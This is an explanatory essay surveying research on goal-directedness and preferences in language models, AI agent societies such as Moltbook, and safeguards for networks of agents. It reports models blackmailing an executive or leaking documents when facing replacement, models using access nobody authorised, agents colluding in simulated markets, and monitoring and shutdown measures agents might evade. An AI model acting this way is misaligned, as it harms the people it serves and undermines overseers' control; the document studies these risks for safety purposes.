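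A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers may have trained it to give short answers and finish quickly, so it may be building a less precise tower in order to meet those earlier aims. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goals set in the experiment. They also left out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies, so their results do not cover the kind of model that Hägele and colleagues tested a few months later.

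### Changing the route

Goal-directed behaviour, as defined here, changes when the means of reaching the goal change. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a map of a small maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They then changed the route without making it harder, by reflecting or rotating the maze, swapping its rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal.

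None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. A model that had only learned to move down and to the right should have done worse on a rotated maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model also achieved the intermediate goal of fetching the key and reached the final goal in every run.

The model had more trouble with a useless key. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it reached the goal in 71 percent of runs when one route contained a key and in 76 percent when neither did. The model could adapt its route to a new maze, but it could not reliably ignore a key that didn't help it reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress.

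They also trained a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. Its maps were blurry but usually placed the model and the goal near their real positions. A model that moves the wrong way because it is wrong about the maze can still be pursuing the goal, and the maps make it possible to distinguish such mistakes from a lack of direction. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one.

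The probes also found traces of plans. After the model had reasoned, a probe could predict its next move 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess. Probes were best at predicting five moves in a row before the model had reasoned, but even then they were right only 7 percent of the time.

List's account of agency requires the map to cause the behaviour, not just to be readable. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity at a single layer of the network, the model's moves did not change; they changed only when the researchers intervened in all layers at once. The model may well store its map in many places, but the experiment does not establish that this map guides its moves. The experiment also covers only one fairly small model and one simple kind of task.

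### Consistent preferences

The researchers chose the goal in each of these tests, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that models already have. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. Each model saw the pairs in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

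They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If x has a mean of 2, y has a mean of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. If one set of means and variances predicts most of the choices, the preferences are consistent.

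The fit was better for larger models, which were also more decisive. The largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled groups of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. Some of the values were unwelcome, such as a model ranking its own existence above human well-being.

These results seem to support the prediction that capable AIs come to look like maximisers, which the coherence theorems could not establish. But the models had to choose A or B. If Thornley's museum buyer had to choose between the manuscript and the vase, and picked each half of the time, the analysis would show exact indifference even though the buyer's preferences are incomplete.

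A second difficulty is that a model's answer to a question has no consequences for the model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that models' stated preferences often differ from their behaviour, as people's do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that preferences inferred from these choices described later actions much better than stated preferences did.

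Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the pairwise choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The original finding held up well, with each model's ranking correctly predicting about 94 percent of the choices that the researchers had set aside. They then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. The models wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and the researchers promised in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Other AI models judged the work without seeing the promises.

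| What changed in the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting work, ties excluded |
|---|---|
| An appeal to do the best possible work, compared with no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, compared with "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| An outcome the model ranked highly, compared with one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A harmful outcome, compared with no outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own rankings of outcomes made no detectable difference to how well they worked. The models had room to improve, since a direct appeal improved their work. They also responded to some consequences, since they did worse when winning would fund something harmful, most likely because developers train models to avoid helping with harm. A model might still have strong preferences without working harder for the outcomes it prefers, so the experiment leaves open whether its ranking affects what it does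 when it can bring about the preferred outcome directly.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required models to perform the tasks they chose, which brings the experiment closer to testing choices with consequences. All twenty models, from ten providers, had similar preferences, such as for explaining a concept or solving a technical problem. This matters for the idea that many AIs would keep one another in check, because systems from rival companies may have similar preferences without being coordinated. However, a shared preference for explaining concepts is very different from a shared aim for the world.

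A model may also have more than one set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. If a model chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, a single ranking with random noise implies that it chooses A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

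A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. This resembles the board of directors whose majority votes go in a circle, with each attempt drawing on one director's opinion. A user might therefore get different priorities in each conversation, and two instances of a model might disagree about ends as well as means. Chawla and colleagues stress that the models only behave *as if* they had several rankings. These apparent rankings also need not reflect values. Some models seemed to have four rankings of how long radioactive isotopes last, a question with one correct answer, so they may just use several rules of thumb.

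The disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues is smaller than it appears, because their very low rate of circular choices came from the largest models and the rule about percentages is stricter than a ban on circular choices. Neither study tests whether models adapt their methods, since the models never have to pursue what they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new situations. A model's preferences can thus be stable from one question to the next and still be fairly easy for its developers to change.

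### Blackmail and unauthorised actions

Tests of strategic misbehaviour give a different impression. In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read and send emails. In some versions, a model learned that the company planned to replace it, or that the company's aims conflicted with the model's assignment. Some models then blackmailed an executive or leaked confidential documents. The blackmail was more than a random slip, because a model had to notice a useful secret, work out whom it would hurt and write a suitable threat.

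Even so, the tests do not show that the models had a lasting goal. Anthropic designed the scenarios so that misbehaviour was an obvious way out, and a model may have continued the story in a way that its training texts made likely. A measure like that of Hägele and colleagues would count blackmail as mostly bias if a model did it in 90 percent of runs and as mostly variance if it did it in 10 percent, although each instance would do the executive the same harm. Newer models are harder to test this way because their training data may include descriptions of the scenarios.

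In 2026, developers reported in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, that some models went beyond what their users had authorised, for example by using access that nobody had given them for the task. These models were often still trying to complete their assigned work, so Everitt and colleagues' measure could rate them as highly goal-directed. This is one reason a high score is not always desirable. The researchers point out that many ethical principles depend on *partial* goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

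An agent that oversteps its permissions only to finish a job needs tighter permissions and better training about limits. If the agent is overstepping to pursue a goal of its own, those measures may only teach it to be more careful. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by canceling the task halfway through while leaving the agent running with its access intact. An agent that was overstepping only to finish the job should then stop.

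## The claim that intelligence is a society, inside models and between them

Chawla, Thompson and Young found that a single model can choose as if it had several rankings of what it prefers. Some researchers think that a model also resembles a group in the way it reasons, and that this changes what we should expect from strong AI. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the picture of one mind that improves itself until it surpasses everybody else. They call it "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They expect intelligence to grow more like a city, through dealings between eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents. They offer three kinds of support:

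- Reasoning models already solve hard problems by holding debates within themselves.
- Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language and writing, and not from better individual brains.
- People and AI agents already work together in mixed teams, which they call "centaurs".

All of this concerns how intelligence works, whereas Bostrom's singleton concerns who makes the decisions at the top. His conclusion might therefore hold even if the social theory is completely right.

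### Debate inside a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, looked for signs of conversation in this working. They gave 8,262 problems in science, mathematics, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to related models without the same training in reasoning.

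Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the texts. It counted how often each one contained a question and its answer, a change of perspective, a conflict between perspectives or a reconciliation of them. It also estimated how many voices each text contained, assigned every word to one of them, and rated each voice's personality and expertise. It found five voices in R1's working on a chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. After adjusting for length, the share of texts with a question and its answer was 35 percentage points higher for R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, the related ordinary model. The share with a change of perspective was 21 points higher.

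To check the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It attributed 82 percent of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69 percent in debates with four. So the judge can tell speakers apart when there are several. But it would presumably also find several voices in a play by one author, so its count doesn't show how many thinkers produced R1's text.

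Kim and colleagues also tested whether conversation helps. They used an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, rather than R1 or QwQ-32B. They picked out a feature in the model's internal activity that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened or weakened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5, 8 and 20 can reach 45 with (8 − 3) × 5 + 20.

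| Change to the feature | Share of 1,024 Countdown problems solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

The strengthened model also asked itself more questions and contradicted itself more often. The experiment supports a weaker claim than Evans and colleagues' conclusion that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. Weakening the feature lowered the model's score by only about 3 percentage points, which suggests that its ordinary skill depended little on the feature. The strengthened model also checked its results and abandoned dead ends more often. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, such habits accounted for about a fifth of the gain. The rest may have come from the exchange of perspectives, or from something else that changed when the feature was strengthened.

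The training experiments are better evidence that dialogue is useful. Kim and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. As its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 percent, it began to question and contradict itself more. Before this training, the researchers also showed some models examples of dialogue and others monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of training, the Qwen model shown dialogues solved about 38 percent of the problems, compared with 28 percent for the one shown monologues. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent. However, a Qwen model shown no examples eventually caught up with the one shown dialogues, so for Qwen the dialogues mainly made learning faster.

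### Whether the voices are agents

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether R1's written reasoning records a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. For forecasts about power, it matters whether the voices have goals of their own. R1's voices share one set of weights, one text and one task. The sceptical checker and the voice it contradicts are both trying to identify the right chemical.

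Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose that a member of a society must be able to pursue its own objective even when it conflicts with those of other members or the whole system. They consider a programming system in which one agent plans, another writes the code and a third reviews it. These agents have different jobs but no independent objectives, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole system. The voices in a chain of thought are even less separate, because none of them can run without the others.

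A voice would look more like an agent if it kept returning to the same aim across many problems, even when that made the final answer worse. The experiments measured conversational styles and accuracy, not lasting aims. Until somebody finds such a voice, it seems better to describe R1 as one system that argues with itself before it answers. Even an AI with one fixed goal, such as Bostrom's example of calculating pi forever, could be very good at debating with itself about how to get more computers.

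### Earlier leaps and mixed teams

The historical argument begins with primates. According to Evans and colleagues, primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of habitats. Language then let people build on existing knowledge without having to work it out again. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the whole economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

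This is a plausible account of human history, but people had few alternatives to social organisation because they couldn't enlarge a brain or copy a gifted scribe. Developers can enlarge a model and copy it as often as their computers allow. The history therefore shows that social organisation is one route to greater intelligence, but not whether AI needs it as much as people did.

Evans and colleagues also compare the growth of AI to the major transitions in evolution. In several of those transitions, independent units merged into one, as when single cells became parts of bodies. Most cells in an animal now help it reproduce instead of founding their own lineages. If AI followed that path, a society of agents could be a stage on the way to one very large agent.

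Mixed teams of people and AI exist, whether one person directs many agents, one AI serves many people, or larger groups of both work together. It is less clear how long people will have much to contribute. In the chess teams that Gwern describes, human mistakes increasingly decided the games. Creative work may be different. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with 879 people in which AI-only networks started creatively but became less diverse from round to round. Mixed networks stayed creative and were the most diverse overall.

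### A theorem about diverse problem-solvers

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, give a more formal reason to expect the best results from groups. They are optimistic that AI will one day surpass people in every intellectual field, but they think a diverse team of AI agents will get further than a single superintelligent model. Such a team can explore more ideas, keep unpopular ones alive for longer, and let some members take risks while others check the evidence. For decades, most doctors thought stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the unpopular bacterial explanation, and by 1984 they had strong evidence for it.

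Their mathematical support comes from a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Suppose three AI models search for a good battery recipe among four, which score 20, 60, 80 and 100. Each model starts from one recipe, improves it as far as it can, and stops.

| | Starts at 20 | Starts at 60 | Starts at 80 | Starts at 100 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 90 |
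| **Model Y** | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| **Model Z** | 20 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 70 |
| **Two copies of X** | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| **Y and Z taking turns** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

X is the best individual model, but a second copy of X gets stuck wherever the original does. Together, the weaker models Y and Z always find the best recipe because they don't get stuck in all the same places. If they start with a recipe that scores 20, Y raises the score to 60, Z raises it to 80, and Y then raises it to 100.

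Hong and Page's theorem requires several conditions:

- All the problem-solvers agree on which solutions are better, and none of them ever exchanges a solution for a worse one.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- From every solution except the best, at least one of the available solvers can make an improvement.
- One kind of solver has a better average result than every other kind.
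- Organisers draw the solvers from a very large pool that contains many copies of each kind.

Under these conditions, a large enough team chosen at random will do better than an equally large team of the best individuals in the pool. The random team will contain every kind of solver, so somebody can always improve its current solution. If the pool is large enough, the team of the best will consist entirely of copies of the single best solver, and it will sometimes get stuck.

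The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The "best" team loses because it has only one kind of member. In the battery example, a team of X and Y, the two best *different* models, would also score 100 every time, so the example shows a problem with using copies, not with choosing the best models. Hong and Page also ran simulations in which the best solvers were not identical, but those results depend on the kind of problem. In 2019, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the advantage of diversity can disappear when problems are less random, so that skill at one part carries over to others.

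Thompson's objection weakens the argument about AI less than it weakens claims about human teams. No employer can hire a thousand identical engineers, but an AI company can run a thousand copies of its best model, and the theorem describes what this company would be missing. The condition that somebody can always make an improvement is more doubtful for AI. If every available model gets stuck at the same recipe, a team of all of them will too.

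### Whether AI models are different enough

Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make AI agents differ. Developers can add randomness to a model's choice of words, so one copy may find an idea that another misses. They can give copies different roles, such as economist and political theorist. Or they can use models with different training data and designs, which Singer and Garzino Demo consider the deepest kind of diversity.

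They doubt that asking one model to play devil's advocate is enough, because its internal critics will generally share any gap in its training data. This is a problem for anyone who treats a society of thought as a substitute for several models. For example, R1's sceptical checker can't supply a fact that R1 never learned, although it can catch a careless step.

Combining models from different companies may not make a team diverse enough either. Lai and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different language models' answers resembled one another far more than different people's answers did. Another study found the same pattern across more than 70 models and attributed it to the training that aligns models with human preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* also found similar preferences in models from ten providers. Mixed AI teams may still be useful, because two models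 could give similar answers to open questions but make different mistakes in chemistry.

### What happened on Moltbook

Evans and colleagues cite Moltbook as an early example of an AI society. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht created it in January 2026 as a forum like Reddit for AI agents. According to Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans*, more than 152,000 agents joined within days and debated philosophy "all without human intervention". They also discussed their own consciousness, announced a religion called Crustafarianism and posted manifestos against humanity.

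People had more influence on this activity than early reports suggested. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files specifying an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, although some owners leave it more freedom than others. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Journalists found that people could also post directly as any agent.

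Li tried to separate unattended agents from those whose owners kept telling them what to post. The software that runs most of them wakes an agent at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, so an unattended agent should post fairly regularly. He measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts every six hours on average, with a standard deviation of an hour and a half, scores 0.25. Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3 percent as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and 29.9 percent as unclear.

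These figures are rough because they leave out the 82 percent of agents that posted fewer than five times, and because Li had no list of posts that people were known to have prompted. The method may also miss many unattended agents. If an agent wakes every four hours and has a fixed probability p of posting each time, its score will be about √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time would score 0.71 and count as unclear, even if its owner never intervened.

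Li's main check is a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new login details. Irregular agents made up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li says this is because regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice. But regular agents were unusually common over the first few days, which he explains by saying that they needed no manual setup. The two explanations can't both be right, so the shutdown confirms less than he claims.

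Li traced six themes from the most famous posts to their first appearance, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The earliest posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43 percent of posts before the shutdown to 0.06 percent afterwards. Agents often wrote about "my human", but the phrase appeared in the site's instructions to them. Four accounts, probably controlled by one person, posted roughly a third of the comments that Li collected in the early period.

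Much of what the agents did with less direction was dull. Li found that 93.8 percent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent in typical human networks. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents barely adapted to one another and that no lasting leaders or shared points of reference emerged. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work with somewhat different results, in which agents drifted from their assigned roles and towards the kinds of post that received upvotes. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) mentions early evidence that agents regulated one another's behaviour without human moderators.

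*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that activity and popularity among the agents were distributed much as they are in human forums, with a few agents and posts getting most of the attention. Such patterns can arise without friendships, leaders or common projects, so aggregate figures can make a group of agents look more social than it is.

Lai and colleagues followed Moltbook for almost five months. They measured how much an agent's posts within a week differed in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated posts by different Reddit users score about 0.89. Moltbook agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. The agents' posts became less varied over their first weeks, and agents became slightly more similar to one another. Still, about an eighth of the agents ranked in the top fifth for both variety and distinctiveness.

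Interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53 suggest that people supplied much of this variety. Owners of more varied agents more often valued originality. The interviews suggest that these owners also gave their agents broader material and changed it when the posts became repetitive. The study can't show that these habits caused the variety, but its findings fit the case for mixed teams better than the idea of an AI society that develops by itself. Lee and colleagues consider Moltbook useful for studying large numbers of agents, but see little evidence so far that its members have autonomy or lasting objectives of their own.

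### A society that acts as one

Even a true society of AI agents might not spread power. Evans and colleagues themselves observe that a corporation or state can act as a group agent that no member fully controls. Thousands of scientists and engineers argued over designs for the first atomic bombs, but one government controlled the finished weapons. A company could likewise run a million agents that criticise one another's plans and then carry out the one its directors choose.

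If diverse teams think better, diversity could even help a leading company pull further ahead. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that AI teams avoid many of the problems that disagreement causes between people, such as personal friction and slow communication. The company with the most computing power could run the largest and most varied team, and it could copy useful ideas from everyone else.

Moltbook shows how a varied population can depend on one operator. Its agents had thousands of owners, but when the site went offline, none of the agents could post there. Having many agents is not enough to keep power dispersed. At least some groups must also control their own computers, money and other resources, and be able to refuse a common plan.

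Evans and colleagues worry that belief in a single superintelligence leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". This is a fair objection to a policy aimed only at one enormous model. But a rule that stops any company from gaining a decisive lead would still be useful if the company's AI turned out to be a society.

### Institutional alignment

The most practical part of the proposal is institutional alignment, which keeps AI agents in line through roles, rules and checks between them as well as through each agent's training. Developers commonly train a model by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents that deal mostly with one another.

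Their model is the courtroom. A trial works because the judge, the attorneys and the jury have well-defined roles, no matter who fills them. An attorney may argue for one side because another argues for the other, and neither decides the case. An AI institution could work the same way. If a company's AI rejects a job applicant, a second AI could argue that the rejection was discriminatory, the first could defend its decision, and a third could decide under rules that neither of the others can change.

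Evans and colleagues want governments to have their own AI systems for such checks. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system, and a court's AI might examine whether the risk assessments of another branch of government meet constitutional standards. Companies' systems would also check the government's. People would fill some of the roles too, and no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, would regulate itself.

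The courtroom comparison also shows that roles alone aren't enough. Courts remove judges who have a financial interest in a case and punish jurors who take bribes, because it matters who fills the roles. If the judge and both attorneys were copies of one model, they might share its blind spots, or even an unwanted goal that led them to work together while appearing to disagree. Institutional alignment therefore still needs well-trained agents, preferably from several sources.

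A court also needs somebody to enforce its decisions. Lee and colleagues, who also want to treat safety as a property of institutions, cite simulated markets in which AI agents split the trade among themselves instead of competing. In later work, curbing this collusion took strict enforcement. Outside a simulation, the enforcer must be able to cut off an agent's money, computing power or access to other systems, even if a powerful company owns the agent. An enforcer that could do this to every agent in the world would have much of the power of a singleton.

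## Google DeepMind's hypothesis of general intelligence spread over many agents

The first artificial general intelligence (AGI) may not be a single system if, as Evans and colleagues think, intelligence grows through interactions among many agents. Google DeepMind researchers explored this possibility in December 2025 in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Under their patchwork AGI hypothesis, this ability could first arise from coordination among many agents, none of which is general alone.

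The idea resembles Drexler's AI services, which Tomašev and colleagues cite, but Drexler described an arrangement that developers could choose. A patchwork could form without anybody choosing it, as companies connect their agents for ordinary business reasons. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people might not recognise it at first, in which case nobody would test it or add safeguards as a developer would with a powerful new model.

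### One financial report, four agents

Their example is a financial analysis of a company:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work and asks Agent B to collect information.
2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C reads the filings and extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures.
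5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The four agents can analyse a company's finances only as a group. Alone, Agent D can calculate a trend but has no figures to start from, and Agent A can write a summary but has nothing to summarise.

A team of agents that writes financial reports is far from AGI. To count as AGI, the network would have to assemble a suitable team for nearly any task that people do, including unplanned ones. Some members could be human. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work but hire a person to inspect a warehouse, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense.

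### Why companies would use specialists

The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks. Suppose a company processes a million invoices a month. A leading model costs 5 cents per invoice and gets 99.5 percent right, while a specialised one costs half a cent and gets 99 percent right. The leading model costs $45,000 more and avoids 5,000 errors, so it is worth the money only if an average error costs the company more than $9. Tomašev and colleagues expect many companies to choose the cheaper model, which creates demand for specialised models and for software that sends each task to the right one. They add that specialised models may stay slightly cheaper even if leading models become much cheaper. But a small saving may not cover the cost of finding and checking another supplier.

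Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a mathematical reason to expect specialists to do well. A single model that learns very different tasks has to compromise, because the settings that are best for one task are not best for another. They compare such a model with K specialists, each of which learns one task. N is the number of training examples, D is the number of dimensions the single model has to cover, and d is the number in the hardest specialised task. If we ignore constants:

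error of the single model ≈ N^(−1/D)

error of the specialists ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

With ten specialists, a D of 20, a d of 5 and a billion examples, the single model's error is about 0.35 and the specialists' is about 0.16. With only a million examples, the single model does better, with an error of 0.50 compared with 0.63. The comparison also assumes that the system always picks the right specialist and that the single model doesn't use the way the tasks divide up. Real models can use it, and some contain internal "experts" with a router that chooses between them. The mathematics therefore supports a division of labour, but this could happen inside one model.

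Separate agents also need a way to find and understand one another. Engineers would have to build 4,950 custom connections to link every pair in a group of a hundred agents, but with a shared standard each agent needs only one connection. Two such standards are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents exchange messages and tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think that standards like these could contribute as much to general ability as better agents do.

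The network's growth would also depend on how much it costs companies to replace human work with agents. The network will remain sparse if the cost stays high, but it could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards if the cost falls close to zero. The network's abilities could also jump abruptly, with no change in tests of the individual agents, if somebody releases an orchestrator that is much better at combining skills the agents already have.

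### Signs that a patchwork has emerged

Tomašev and colleagues suggest several signs to look for:

- Groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve, in enough fields to count as general intelligence.
- The hardest tasks that the best teams can complete become harder.
- New combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability more often.
- Part of the network settles into a stable, closely connected group, an "intelligence core".

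All of these would be hard to interpret. A hundred agents can form about 3.9 million different teams of four, so nobody can test every team in advance. Agents may also copy themselves, create helpers or disappear between tests. A closely connected group may just be a shop's ordering agent and its suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a patchwork might emerge gradually, with no clear moment of arrival, so they recommend tracking trends in what groups can do as well as setting thresholds.

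### An automated firm or a market

Tomašev and colleagues consider that a network could organise itself as a firm or as a market. Fully automated firms could be group agents, with beliefs and goals that their members lack. In a market, prices combine the decisions of many participants without anyone having to aim at the overall result.

An automated firm and a market of agents can look alike from the outside. If Agent D breaks down, the firm will replace it, and in a market another supplier will take over the work. The difference is easier to see when customers stop paying for financial reports. Agents in a market would move to other work, but a firm with its own goal of producing financial reports would spend its savings to continue, or try to persuade customers that they still needed the reports.

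The difference matters when something goes wrong. Suppose Agent C misreads a loss as a profit, and a pension fund buys shares because of the report.

| | Automated firm | Market that no one directs |
|---|---|---|
| **Who pays for the loss** | The firm, much as a company pays for its employees' mistakes | The owners of the agents responsible, once somebody has traced the error |
| **What a penalty can change** | The firm's plans, if it has money or permissions to lose | The behaviour of individual owners and agents |
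| **How to stop it** | Stop the orchestrator and everything it has started | Pause trading or change the rules, because other agents can replace any that are removed |

Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law as a precedent, since it holds a company liable as a single unit. This helps with an automated firm but less with a market, which has no shared bank account or directors. Even a firm may be hard to switch off. If Agent D has hired two helpers from another company, they may keep running after Agent A stops. An off switch for the group therefore requires a record of every task one agent has passed to another.

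### A bias that appears only in the group

Testing each agent alone may not be enough, as Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed with a simple game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They created populations of 24 agents, all running the same language model, and repeatedly picked two at random. Each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. The agents could see their last five rounds, but they didn't know they belonged to a population, and nothing rewarded the whole population for agreeing.

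Each population still settled on a single letter. All the agents had done so by round 15 with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Llama 2 took longer. A population of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

The researchers then offered only the letters Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. Populations of Claude agents chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

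The Llama 3.1 bias came from the way agents responded to their memories. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85 percent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 percent of the time. Each agent had the bias all along, but it appeared only after certain experiences, so a tester who examined an agent with no memories would miss it.

Ashery and colleagues also measured how many agents it takes to overturn a convention. They started with populations that agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other.

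| Model | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any outside pressure. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. An attacker who wanted to change a convention among AI agents might need to control two-thirds of them or only a single agent, depending on the model and the convention. These conventions were arbitrary letters, however. A convention that agents have good reasons to keep, such as checking an invoice before paying it, may be harder to overturn.

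Critics objected that the models might have learned about such experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the critics overlook the collective bias and the tipping points. This is a good answer about the bias, because knowing the game would help agents agree but wouldn't lead them to M in particular. Ashery and colleagues also found collective bias when they replaced the letters with random six-character strings.

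### Four layers of safeguards

Since individually safe agents can form an unsafe group, Tomašev and colleagues propose regulating how agents interact as well as the agents themselves. They imagine agents working in a controlled market with four layers of protection.

| Layer | Mechanism | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| **Market design** | Monitored gateways to the outside world | A dangerous group of agents spreads or interferes with banks and power stations |
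| | Fees for harm to other users | Agents fill a shared database with useless copies |
| | Circuit breakers that slow or pause activity | Rapid automated reactions turn a small error into a crash |
| **Safety of each agent** | Tests of resistance to hostile instructions | Text hidden in a web page takes over an agent |
| | A reliable way to interrupt an agent and its helpers | Part of the group continues after an overseer stops the task |
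| **Monitoring** | Analysis of which agents work together | General intelligence emerges without anybody noticing |
| | Secret and changing alarm thresholds | Agents keep their activity just below a known limit |
| | Tools for reconstructing past events | Investigators can't find the decision that caused the harm |
| **Regulation** | Legal liability for harm by groups | Every owner blames another owner's agent |
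| | Insurance with higher premiums for riskier agents | Careless owners leave others to pay for accidents |
| | Limits on the concentration of power | One group gains enough computing power to resist correction |

The market's design could include a fee for submitting information to a shared database. The fee would be high for a text that is 95 percent redundant, because redundant text makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. It would be low for new information that others can verify. Before taking on a risky job, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

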